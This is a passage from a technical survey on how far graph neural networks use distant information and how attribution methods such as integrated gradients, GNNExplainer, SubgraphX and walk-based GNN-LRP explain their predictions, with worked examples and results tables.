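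Bianchi trained a model that solves for the final state directly, then ran the same weights for a limited number of steps. On lines of 120 nodes, $R_{90}$ was 23 hops with the direct solution, 7 after 20 steps, and still only 18 after 160 steps. The square-root rule also gives about 7 hops for 20 steps. Limiting the steps raised the squared error from less than a millionth of the target's squared size to 2.5 times that size, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

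Local models can cover the same range in fewer steps by using negative as well as positive weights. Chebyshev polynomials, a standard way of combining the results of successive steps, let walks of different lengths partly cancel, so the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the range instead of its square. Information still travels at most one hop per step.

### Bianchi's four diagnoses

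Bianchi classifies failures by the stage at which distant information disappears. His paper is a preprint, whereas the papers by Topping and colleagues and by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica appeared at peer-reviewed conferences. He distinguishes:

- **The limit of reach.** The architecture makes it impossible for the input to affect the output.
- **The approximation gap.** The model runs a limited number of steps of a computation that would need more to finish.
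- **The alignment gap.** Training produces a model that relies on different distances from those the task requires.
- **The execution gap.** The running program departs from what the trained weights would give under accurate computation, for example because it rounds numbers too coarsely.

An alignment gap can arise even between models that can represent the same functions. Bianchi compared two filters that combine the results of up to 20 steps, one using Chebyshev polynomials and the other using plain powers of the averaging matrix. Both can compute the same functions. He trained them to copy a label over 2 to 10 hops. At 20 hops, the Chebyshev version was right 99.7% of the time, while the plain-power version was right 19.3% of the time, no better than guessing among five labels. The plain powers are so similar to one another that training has trouble finding the right combination.

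An execution gap can leave the range almost unchanged or even increase it. Bianchi ran a trained Chebyshev model, Stable-ChebNet, with 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. Its normalised squared error rose by 0.077, from about 0.02, but its $R_{90}$ barely changed. In another test, he stopped an equation solver inside a model after five rounds. The average $R_{90}$ rose from about 20 hops to 39, although the predictions became far worse. An auditor who looked only at the range would miss the rounding problem and might mistake the solver's error for better use of distant nodes.

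These diagnoses show where a model fails but don't fully explain why. A model may respond weakly to a node within reach because of over-squashing, poor training, or a task that never rewarded a stronger response. Bianchi accepts that weak influence alone does not identify the mechanism.

### Copying a label over longer distances

Bianchi's main comparison uses Marked PathCopy, the task in which a model must copy a source's label to a query node and ignore three distractors. He trained nine graph models on 5,000 lines with the source 2 to 10 hops from the query. Eight of them reached at least 99.6% accuracy on new graphs at every one of these distances. The ninth, SONAR, never learned the task. He then tested longer distances without further training. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

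| Model | Reach | 11 hops | 12 hops | 15 hops | 20 hops | 21 hops | 40 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 20 | 55% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AMP | 20 | 43% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MP-SSM | 20 | 97% | 59% | 20% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| A-DGN | 20 | 93% | 38% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Tikhonov GNN | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 98% | 30% | 24% | 20% |
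| GraphGPS | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRIT | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stable-ChebNet is the only model whose accuracy collapses at the limit of its reach. It copies 95% of labels correctly at 20 hops and falls to chance at 21. GatedGCN, AMP, MP-SSM and A-DGN are at chance by 15 hops, although their architectures can reach 20. The Tikhonov GNN, which solves a system of equations over the whole graph, also fails well within its reach. The two graph transformers, GraphGPS and GRIT, make no errors at 40 hops.

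Longer distances also mean larger graphs, so Bianchi checked whether size was the problem. He kept the graphs the same and moved the query to within 2 to 10 hops of the source. All eight models then copied correctly. He also changed the source's label when the query was 15 hops away. GatedGCN's and AMP's answers never changed, and MP-SSM's changed in only 2.5% of cases. When he changed the distractors' labels instead, MP-SSM's answer changed about half the time, which shows that it was responding to irrelevant nodes rather than the source.

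The experiment shows that a model can reach distant nodes and be almost perfectly accurate at shorter distances, yet still fail to use the distant nodes. An unlucky learning rate probably isn't the reason, because GatedGCN, AMP and A-DGN showed the same pattern with other training settings. GatedGCN was trained only on examples of up to 10 hops, so it might still learn to copy over 15 if trained on longer distances.

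A line with one relevant node also suits attention unusually well, because a model can find the source by its marker without tracking distance. In another task, Bianchi required every node to output a weighted average of all the inputs, with weights that decline slowly with distance. GraphGPS placed 38.5% of its influence beyond 20 hops but used the wrong weights, so its normalised squared error was 0.265, compared with 0.023 for Stable-ChebNet, which placed no influence beyond 20 hops.

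### How average error hides a missing signal

A model can ignore every distant input and still have a low average error, because those inputs may have little effect on the correct output. Bianchi demonstrates this with ResolventCopy, a task in which the correct output at $v$ is a weighted sum of all inputs, with known weights $K_{vu}$ that shrink with distance. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, ignoring some of them adds an expected squared error equal to the sum of their squared weights. In the long-range version of the task, nodes more than 20 hops away account for only 1.6–1.9% of the total over all nodes, so ignoring all of them adds little error.

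Squaring the weights makes the distant nodes' share look especially small, because it shrinks small weights proportionally more than large ones. Influence is calculated without squaring the weights, and in one of Bianchi's measurements the same distant nodes held 12.6% of it.

His tail error removes the nearby nodes from the calculation. Let $\hat K_{vu}$ be the model's derivative of the output at $v$ with respect to the input at $u$. For a radius $r_0$,

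$$E_{\text{tail}}(v; r_0) = \frac{\sum_{u:\, d(u,v) > r_0} \big(\hat K_{vu} - K_{vu}\big)^2}{\sum_{u:\, d(u,v) > r_0} K_{vu}^2}$$

A perfect model scores 0 and a model with no response to distant nodes scores 1. The results with $r_0 = 20$ were:

| Model | Normalised squared error | Tail error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solution of the final state | 0.000002 | 0.00002 |
| Chebyshev, 20 steps | 0.028 | 1.000 |
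| Averaging with restart, 20 steps | 0.291 | 1.000 |

The Chebyshev model has lost the distant signal completely, even though its average error is under 3%, which many users would accept. The averaging model has the same tail error but also gets many nearby weights wrong, so an auditor needs both the average error and the tail error. The model that solves for the final state is mainly a check on the method, because Bianchi built the correct decay rates into it.

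A model can have a tail error of 1 either because it ignores distant nodes or because it gives each of them exactly twice the correct weight. Computing the error also requires the correct weights, which are rarely available outside synthetic tasks. It is only worth computing when the tail matters, which is not the case in the shorter-range version of ResolventCopy, where less than two millionths of the squared weight lies beyond 20 hops.

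### Matched atoms in real molecules

For real molecules, nobody knows the correct weight of every distant atom, so Bianchi tested whether information about the rest of the molecule improves a prediction. He used data from the ECHO-Charge task, part of the ECHO benchmark introduced in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025) by Miglior and colleagues. In this task, a model predicts each atom's partial charge, a measure of how electrons are distributed across the molecule. Bianchi removed one input, the atom's distance from the molecule's centre of mass, because it would have given even a local model information about the whole molecule.

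He then looked for pairs of atoms in different molecules whose surroundings within two, three or four bonds were indistinguishable to the models. He selected 1,000 pairs without looking at their charges and kept the 240 whose charges differed by more than a preset threshold. Each model had to predict which atom had the larger charge, once from the whole molecules and once from the matched surroundings alone. The matched surroundings alone always produce a tie, which he scored as 50%.

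| Model | Average error per atom (elementary charges) | Correct with whole molecules | Correct when four bonds match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.0059 | 69.0% | 64.8% |
| GatedGCN, 20 layers | 0.0060 | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| GraphGPS | 0.0064 | 63.9% | 60.6% |
| A-DGN | 0.0066 | 63.8% | 55.8% |
| GatedGCN, 3 layers | 0.0069 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| SONAR | 0.0077 | 61.5% | 50.6% |
| Stable-ChebNet | 0.0078 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
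| MP-SSM | 0.0085 | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Tikhonov GNN | 0.0090 | 57.0% | 56.1% |

GRIT got 69% of the pairs right when given whole molecules and 50% when given local views. Every other model except the three-layer GatedGCN also did reliably better with whole molecules. The three-layer model cannot use anything beyond three bonds, so its score of exactly 50% on the four-bond matches confirms that the test works as intended.

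The three-layer GatedGCN predicts charges with a lower average error than SONAR, Stable-ChebNet, MP-SSM and the Tikhonov GNN, although all four make better use of remote atoms. Someone who chose a model by average error could easily pick one that uses almost no information from those atoms.

The evidence for very long distances is weaker. This test counts an atom five bonds away as remote, so the result for GRIT does not show that GRIT uses atoms 15 or 20 bonds away. Only 55 pairs match through four bonds, and several models score slightly above 50% on them. These results come from Bianchi's preprint, although the ECHO benchmark appeared at a peer-reviewed conference.

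### A test case from optimisation

Reach and influence are easy to confuse in *A General Neural Backbone for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization via Dual Attention*, a peer-reviewed paper by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026). They study planning problems that have linear costs and constraints and in which some variables must be whole numbers. They represent each problem as a graph with one node per variable and one per constraint, and link each variable to every constraint it appears in. A model then predicts the best values of the yes-or-no variables, which helps conventional software find a solution faster.

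Huang and colleagues compared a two-layer GNN with a four-layer attention model on a randomly drawn problem whose most distant nodes were seven hops apart. They measured how much every other node influenced each variable's prediction and averaged that influence by distance. In the GNN, the influence almost vanished beyond three hops, while in the attention model it was still substantial at seven. They conclude that their model captures long-range dependencies that the GNN does not use.

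The GNN shows no influence at seven hops because it cannot reach that far. Each layer passes messages from variables to constraints and back, a distance of two hops, so its two layers reach four hops. Its influence at five, six and seven hops must be exactly zero, regardless of what it learned. The attention model can reach seven hops because it lets all variables exchange information directly with each other, and does the same for constraints.

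The result at four hops is more informative because the GNN can reach variables at that distance. As Huang and colleagues point out, those variables still had almost no influence. But the researchers measured only one problem, and an average over many nodes can hide a few important ones. The measurement also cannot establish whether over-squashing caused this or the network had little use for those variables.

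The attention model did predict better, getting 5.3% of variables wrong on this type of problem compared with 6.8% for the GNN. But the two models differ in depth and design as well as reach. GNN-SSM, an architecture designed to reduce over-smoothing and over-squashing, got 6.7% wrong, so the attention model's gain may not come from reducing those two problems. A fairer test of influence would use a four-layer GNN, whose eight-hop reach covers the whole graph. Huang and colleagues found that GNNs trained on another type of problem became unstable beyond two layers, but they report influence by distance only for the two-layer version.

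Graph transformers' higher scores on the Long Range Graph Benchmark are an earlier example of a gap between architectures that is easy to misread. Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-tuned models in *Where Did the Gap Go?* (2023), and basic tuning removed the gap entirely on several datasets. They also found that the image datasets lacked a standard rescaling of their input features and that the code for one of the benchmark's accuracy measures was faulty.

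The gap closed on both Peptides datasets, which fits the later finding by Bamberger and colleagues that these tasks are largely local. On Peptides-struct, most of the improvement came from replacing the linear layer that turns the final vectors into a prediction with a two-layer network, which does not help information travel between distant nodes.

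## Attributing a prediction to nodes, edges and subgraphs

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input, which can be a node, a node feature, an edge or a whole subgraph, contributed to one prediction. Attributions help explain a decision the model has already made, such as refusing a loan. Influence is not enough for this because it measures sensitivity to small changes.

### Contribution and sensitivity

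Contribution and influence can rank the same nodes in opposite orders. On the earlier path a–b–c–d–e, suppose a holds 1, b holds 0 and c holds 6, and every node twice takes the mean of itself and its direct neighbours. Node a then ends with the value

$$\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 1+\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 0+\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 6=\tfrac{17}{12}$$

Node c has the smallest influence of the three, 1/6, but it contributes 1 of the total output of 17/12, or 71%. Node b has as much influence as a but contributes nothing, because its input is 0. Ranking the nodes by influence would therefore put c, the most distant contributor, last.

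Researchers do not always distinguish attribution from influence. Huang and colleagues describe their measurements on planning problems as gradient-based attribution, but they recorded the length of the gradient, which is influence in the sense used here.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method, Input×Gradient, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. On the path, it gives attributions of 5/12, 0 and 1, which add up to the output because the model is linear. Saliency, a related method, uses only the derivative, so it measures influence.

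Input×Gradient misses contributions wherever the model's output is flat. If a model outputs its input up to a cap of 1, an input of 3 gets a score of 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Integrated gradients instead average the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a model output $s$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

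With a baseline of 0, the derivative in the example is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 after that. Its average is 1/3, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation. If every node on the path has a baseline of 2, the attributions of a, b and c become −5/12, −10/12 and 8/12. They now sum to −7/12 because the output is 7/12 below 2, and b's attribution is the largest in magnitude instead of zero. A baseline of 0 makes sense when 0 means that a word is absent from a document, but no atom has all its features equal to 0.

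### Deleting nodes and links

An auditor can also delete a node or link and record how much the output changes. If the auditor deletes the link b–c, nodes a and b average only with each other, and a ends at 1/2. The output falls by 11/12, which is less than the 1 that c had contributed, because the deletion also changes the averaging weights. Node b now divides by two instead of three, so the weight of a's own input rises from 5/12 to 1/2 and offsets part of the loss.

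The distortion is larger for the link a–b. Everything that c sends to a passes through this link, but deleting it lowers the output by only 5/12, because a then keeps its own value of 1 undiluted. The auditor can avoid this distortion by setting the message along the link to zero and leaving the divisors unchanged. A third option is to give each link a weight of 1 and take the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, which is the edge gradient.

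| Link | Edge gradient | Message set to zero | Link deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 16/12 | 14/12 | 5/12 |
| b–c | 12/12 | 12/12 | 11/12 |

Deletion ranks b–c first, while the other two methods rank a–b first, so a report that lists "important links" should state how the averages were handled.

Deletion also fails on redundant inputs, as in the earlier case of an output equal to the larger of two values. If a grid operator's model outputs the larger of two distant readings and both are 1, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of 0.

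The effect of a deletion can also be specific to one graph. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a molecule that a model classifies as mutagenic. Removing a carbon–carbon bond had an estimated effect of 0.35 in that molecule. Averaged over a group of randomly altered versions, the effect was 0.03 and not statistically significant, and the group analysis pointed to two nitro groups instead. Yu and colleagues consider the group result more faithful, but it is an average over the altered versions, and the bond may still matter in the original molecule. Some users need an explanation of a single case, such as someone contesting a refused loan.

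### Learned masks

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, considers all the links together. It gives each link $(i,j)$ a mask weight $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the messages by these weights, and looks for a mask that preserves the prediction with few links. In the common implementation it minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y_v, \Phi(v; G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

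The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's original prediction $Y_v$ and its output on the masked graph $G_\Omega$. It is small when the masked graph still gives the original class a high probability. The second term is a size penalty that adds $\alpha$ for every link the mask keeps. The last term is lowest when every weight is close to 0 or 1, so it discourages intermediate weights.

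GNNExplainer fits a new mask for each prediction. PGExplainer, from 2020, trains a separate small network on many predictions to decide which edges to mask out, and can then explain new predictions without retraining.

### When masks and deletions reduce to edge gradients

He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, worked out when these more elaborate methods give the same information as the edge gradient. Their peer-reviewed proofs cover two-class predictions by networks that add up messages and have no constant terms. They leave out the size and entropy penalties, which He and Mishne analyse separately. The results are:

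- In a network with one linear layer, the best mask keeps exactly the links that contribute positively to the predicted class.
- In a deeper network, suppose a link's edge gradient has the same sign at every mask weight from 0 to 1. With the other links fixed, the best weight for that link is 1 if the sign is positive and 0 if it is negative.
- In a linear network with a separate mask for each layer, a link's edge gradient in a layer equals the effect of deleting the link from that layer alone.

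The path shows why the last result needs a separate mask for each layer. With fixed divisors, the output as a function of the weight $\omega$ on a–b is $\tfrac14 + \omega + \tfrac16\omega^2$. The squared term appears because a's value travels to b in the first layer and back in the second, using the link twice. The derivative at $\omega=1$ is 16/12, but setting $\omega$ to 0 lowers the output by 14/12. If each layer had its own weight, no product would contain the same weight twice, so the derivative for each weight would equal the drop from setting that weight to 0. This no longer holds when deletion changes the divisors, as in the last column of the table.

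For nonlinear networks, the deletion result holds only on average, and only if each ReLU unit switches on independently and with the same probability. There is no reason to expect trained networks to meet this condition. The proofs also treat links one at a time, whereas GNNExplainer adjusts all of them at once.

Under these conditions, GNNExplainer's mask depends on the sign of the edge gradient but not its size. A link that barely supported the prediction can get the same weight as one that decided it, and a link that counted against the prediction gets 0, just like an irrelevant one. He and Mishne showed this with a one-layer model that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. The masks matched the links with positive gradients almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would mean identical up to scale). When they ran GNNExplainer on the opposite class,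 it recovered the negative evidence.

They also trained models with one to five layers on eight real datasets. In node-level tasks, few edge gradients changed sign as the mask weight went from 0 to 1, so the condition mostly held. In graph-level tasks, almost all did change sign. The masks still tended to resemble the positive gradients. The theorem does not explain this resemblance, which He and Mishne attribute partly to the penalties.

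### Shapley values and SubgraphX

Shapley values give credit to redundant inputs, which deleting one input at a time can miss. To compute them, we start with no inputs, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output rises with each addition. An input's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In the grid example, whichever reading we add first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each reading gets 1/2.

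The number of combinations doubles with every input, so computing exact Shapley values takes too long for most graphs. SubgraphX, from 2021, therefore approximates them, as Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) note in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. It searches for a subgraph with a high Shapley value, starting from the whole graph and removing nodes step by step. It uses a tree search to choose which removals to explore further.

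### Why remote and scattered evidence can drop out

GNNExplainer's size penalty is higher for distant evidence, because the mask has to keep every link on the route to preserve the signal. He and Mishne give the default penalty in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, as 0.005 per link, so keeping the signal from a node five hops away adds 0.025 to the loss. Suppose that dropping this node lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.97. The cross-entropy then rises by only 0.020, so dropping the node gives a lower total loss. If the same evidence came from a direct neighbour, the penalty would be only 0.005 and the evidence would stay in the explanation.

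The fitting procedure adds a second disadvantage for long routes. The mask weights start at about 1/2 on average, so a signal that crosses $h$ links initially arrives at $(1/2)^h$ of its strength. On a single chain where the source sends one unit of signal and the loss falls by 1 for each unit that arrives, raising the weight of one link lowers the loss at a rate of $(1/2)^{h-1}$, which is 0.0078 for eight hops and 0.0039 for nine. With a penalty of 0.005, the first step strengthens the eight-hop route and weakens the nine-hop route. He and Mishne show that the entropy term then tends to push each weight further in the direction it first moved.

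The mask is also likely to leave out redundant evidence. If either of two distant readings is enough to preserve the prediction, a mask that keeps one route has a lower penalty than a mask that keeps both. The explanation then includes only one reading, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model ignored the other.

A preference for connected subgraphs has a similar effect. SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, which are easier for people to read. If two sources lie five hops from the target on opposite sides, the smallest connected subgraph that contains both has 11 nodes, eight of which only pass information along. An explanation limited to ten nodes must leave out at least one source. *SliceGX* (2025) partly addresses this by labelling the nodes that explain a prediction separately from the connectors that join them to the target. The connectors still take up space, but a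 reader can see that b only carried c's signal.

The recent comparisons of these explainers do not directly test how often such penalties remove a distant dependency. The closest experiment is He and Mishne's infection task, in which a four-layer network predicts the distance to the nearest infected node in a random graph of 1,000 nodes. The network made no errors, and GNNExplainer's masks had an average similarity of 0.85 to the positive gradients. But this figure compares two explanations, so it does not show whether either identified infected nodes four hops away. A direct test would place a known source at increasing distances and vary the size penalty while keeping the model fixed.

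### Attention weights

A node's contribution depends on both its attention weight and what its message contains, so attention weights alone can mislead when used as attributions. If a message of 0 has a weight of 0.9 and a message of 10 has a weight of 0.1, the second message supplies the entire result.

Attention weights also apply to a layer's vectors, which already mix information from several nodes. The averaging on the path is attention with equal weights. In the last layer, a's weights are 1/2 on itself, 1/2 on b and 0 on c, although c supplies most of the output through b. Multiplying the weights of both layers accounts for this route, but the products are 5/12 for a, 5/12 for b and 1/6 for c. These equal the influences and still rank c last.

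A distant node whose message is 0 can lower the output by drawing attention weight away from other nodes, so an auditor can't tell from its weight alone whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Large weights can still serve as hints about which nodes to test by changing their inputs.

### How recent comparisons rate the explainers

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested eight explainers on ten tasks. They deleted edges in the order each explainer ranked them, and scored the explainer by how often this lowered the output faster than deleting edges in a random order. Chance would give a score of roughly 0.5, though ties count as failures and can lower scores. They left out PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which did not meet their conditions on software licences and the range of tasks an explainer could handle.

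*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) uses 50,000 real molecules and tasks with known answers, such as detecting a boron atom or a large ring. One score is the chance that an atom in the relevant pattern ranks above an atom outside it. In molecules without the pattern, no atom should stand out, and the other score is the share of these molecules in which none does.

| Explainer | Link order beats random, node classification (Nerini and colleagues) | Ranks the pattern's atoms first (Proszewska and colleagues) | No false highlight (Proszewska and colleagues) |
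|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SubgraphX | not tested | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Both comparisons favour simple gradient methods for finding what matters to a prediction. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient for most tasks, since integrated gradients took about 100 times as long and performed little better. GNNExplainer ranked node features well, at 0.90, but ranked links barely better than chance. The best explanation for this weakness may be the loss of gradient size that He and Mishne describe, since a mask that sets most of the helpful links to 1 can't rank them. Nerini and colleagues instead attribute it to noise from random perturbations and a lack of access to the model's internals, which is doubtful because GNNExplainer fits its mask by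 gradient descent through the model.

Gradient methods can highlight atoms in molecules that don't contain the pattern. Integrated gradients did so in 61% of these molecules on average, while SubgraphX did so in only 6%. PGExplainer, which scores bonds instead of atoms, was the best at locating relevant bonds but highlighted a bond in 98% of the molecules where none was relevant. An auditor using integrated gradients or PGExplainer to look for a forbidden dependency would get many false alarms.

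Patterns involving rings were the hardest for the explainers to find. The model also performed worst on large rings, but Proszewska and colleagues found that excluding its wrong predictions barely changed the explainers' scores.

Neither comparison can show which explainer is best at finding distant evidence. All the models that Nerini and colleagues used have two layers, so information travels at most two hops. The molecules have about 35 atoms on average, and most of the patterns are single atoms or compact groups.

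### Four explainers on biological networks

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared explainers on signals spread over several nodes. Besides saliency, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. They trained three-layer models on small artificial networks of 8 to 12 nodes. The label depended on a single node, a hub and its neighbours, a connected module, or a chain in which the signal grew stronger. For the last three, they measured the share of attribution that fell on the correct nodes:

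| Signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Module | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Chain | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best on all three. Saliency did best on the single node, ranking it first in every test graph, compared with 70% for integrated gradients and LRP. Higgins and colleagues report the model's accuracy on that task as perfect in one place and about 80% in another, so this result is less certain.

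The design favours methods that multiply by the input. In the hub task, the relevant nodes had values with magnitudes of about 0.8 or 2, while the background noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if a model were equally sensitive to every node, integrated gradients would give the hub and its neighbours higher scores. A test in which some irrelevant nodes also had large values would show whether the high scores come from the model's sensitivity to the relevant nodes or from the size of their inputs.

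Higgins and colleagues then trained a model on gene activity in 1,222 breast cancer samples, using a network of interacting proteins. For each of four known cancer genes, integrated gradients gave the gene itself a score of 0 and its direct neighbours the highest scores, and scores fell with distance beyond them. Around BRCA1, for example, the average score was 0.047 at one hop and 0.00013 at four. GNNExplainer's scores rose with distance instead, from 0.0046 to 0.0657.

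These distances run from a chosen gene, but the model pools all the genes into one prediction, so the decline does not measure the model's range. The zero at the chosen gene also needs checking. Integrated gradients give 0 to any gene whose input equals the baseline, however sensitive the model is to it, and saliency gave high scores to two of the four chosen genes, ESR1 and TP53.

Higgins and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for finding important genes and combined the rankings of several explainers. The tuned combination placed all four known genes in the top 1% of the network. But they had designed the score around the pattern seen at those four genes, so the result still needs to be tested on other genes.

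### Feature attributions for a whole dataset

To learn what a model relies on in general, an auditor has to combine many individual explanations. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) does this for node features. For each class, it picks ten nodes whose internal vectors are as different as possible and computes integrated gradients for each node with a baseline of 0. It then averages the absolute scores and ranks the features.

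To test whether GRAFT's ranking exposes a shortcut, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of all other nodes, then trained new models. GRAFT ranked the feature among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and model, and first in nine. They acknowledge that counting the most common features in the class would also have found it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GRAFT can tell a feature the model uses from one that is merely common.

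Retraining a model from a different random start often changed the rankings. The overlap between two top-20 lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.90 for GCN on Cora but 0.11 for GAT, a model with attention over neighbours, on CiteSeer, another citation network. Low overlap may mean that the retrained models actually use different features. An explanation can also be consistent without being useful. On the Squirrel dataset, GIN's lists were identical every time, but with only those features the model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five classes.

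GRAFT gives one score per feature and none per node. If "missed payments" scored highest in a credit model, the lender would not know whether the model had used the applicant's payments or another person's. The models in these experiments have two layers, so they could not use information from more than two hops away. For a deeper model, an auditor could keep the scores of individual nodes and add them up separately at each hop distance, which would show how far away each feature matters.

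## Attributing a prediction to the walks that carried the information

Adding up node scores at each hop distance shows where the evidence came from, but not how it reached the prediction. On the earlier path, where a holds 1, b holds 0 and c holds 6, Input×Gradient gives b a score of 0, even though everything c contributed to a passed through b. A contribution's source is the node whose input supplied it, and its route is the sequence of nodes it passed through.

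An auditor needs to know the route the information took to decide what to change. Suppose a stranger's missed payments lowered an applicant's credit score, and two chains of links connect the stranger to the applicant, one through a shared employer and one through a former address. The auditor could not tell from the stranger's node score which type of link to remove.

Link scores can also leave it unclear which walks carried the information. Suppose two sources send signals through a hub, and two routes lead from the hub to the target. Each signal may take its own route, or both signals may take both routes. The hub's vector has many entries and can keep the two signals apart, so either case is possible, and every link may have the same score in both.

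*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores walks. A walk consists of one node per layer, from the input to the output, and may stay at a node or return to it. It shows in which layers the information moved to another node and in which it stayed put.

### From node scores to walk scores

Their method, GNN-LRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the explainers that Higgins and colleagues compared. LRP starts with the output and divides it among the nodes of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs. If every node holds a single number, the rule, as Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) write it in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, is

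$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of node $k$, meaning its share of the prediction, and $z_{jk}$ is how much node $j$ in the layer below contributed to $k$'s value.

On the path, the output at a is 17/12, the sum of 1/4 from a's own value and 7/6 from b's value in the last layer. In the layer below, a's value came entirely from a's input, because b's input is 0. One seventh of b's value came from a and six sevenths from c, so b's relevance of 7/6 splits into 1/6 for a and 1 for c. LRP adds the 1/4 and 1/6 for a, which gives relevances of 5/12 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c.

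The sum over $k$ is where the route disappears. GNN-LRP leaves it out and keeps $k$ as an index:

$$R_{jkl\ldots} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_{kl\ldots}$$

Each layer adds one more index, so at the inputs every score belongs to a complete walk:

| Walk | Product of the weights | Input at the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → a → a | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| a → b → a | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| b → a → a | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
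| b → b → a | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| c → b → a | 1/6 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | | 17/12 |

The walks that cross the link a–b total 14/12, which matches the earlier drop in the output when its messages were set to zero.

In a real GNN, each node holds many neurons. GNN-LRP divides the relevance among individual neurons and then adds up the results within each node:

$$R^{b}_{jkl\ldots} = \sum_c \frac{z^{bc}_{jk}}{\sum_{b',j'} z^{b'c}_{j'k}}\, R^{c}_{kl\ldots}$$

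The letters $b$ and $c$ now stand for neurons in nodes $j$ and $k$. The fractions for each neuron $c$ add up to 1, so every layer passes on exactly the relevance it receives. The walk scores therefore add up to the prediction $y$:

$$\sum_{\mathcal W} R_{\mathcal W} = y$$

This is the conservation rule. If the network has constant terms, the rule holds only when the method also distributes their contribution among the inputs.

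Schnake and colleagues give a second justification, based on the links. In a network with $T$ layers of ReLU units and no constant terms, doubling every link weight multiplies the output by $2^T$, because the weights enter once per layer. Around a given input, the output is a sum of terms that each multiply $T$ link weights. The walk scores divide each term according to the order in which information crossed the links.

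A walk can have a high score even if the features of its nodes do not interact. In the path model, the walk c → b → a has the highest score, but the model is linear, so the effect of c's input does not depend on b's.

### Walks in trained models

Schnake and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer GNN that classified sentences as positive or negative, using their grammatical structure as the graph. The GNN misclassified a sarcastic sentence as positive. The relevant walks covered short phrases such as "more entertained" and never connected the words that made the sentence sarcastic. With two layers, no walk could cross more than two grammatical links.

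They also treated VGG-16, an image classifier, as a GNN on a grid of pixels. Earlier work had found that the classifier recognised dumbbells partly by the arms holding them. A heatmap would mark both the arm and the dumbbell, but not show how the network combined them. The walks showed that VGG-16 detected the two separately and combined them near the wrist in its last block.

To check that walks add information, Schnake and colleagues put nodes back into an empty graph in the order given by each explanation and measured how quickly the output rose. For SchNet, a molecular model with three layers here, this measure on the dipole moment (how charge is spread across a molecule) averaged 1.09 for walk scores, 0.87 for node scores and 0.38 for a random order. On the molecule's energy, walk and node scores were almost equal. Schnake and colleagues suggest that longer interactions may explain the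 larger gain on the dipole moment. They call GNN-LRP the best method throughout their benchmark, but GNNExplainer scored slightly higher on the test that put words back into sentences.

### The number of walks

With ten neighbours per node and six layers, $10^6$ walks end at each node, or about 1.8 million if nodes can also keep their own values. The original procedure needs a separate pass through the network for each walk.

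Schnake and colleagues suggest ignoring which node a walk visits at some layers, grouping nodes together at first, or abandoning a partial walk once its relevance falls below a threshold. The threshold is risky when scores have both signs, because large scores can cancel. A partial walk with a relevance of 0.1 may continue into one walk with a score of 5 and another with a score of −4.9.

### Adding up the walks inside a subgraph

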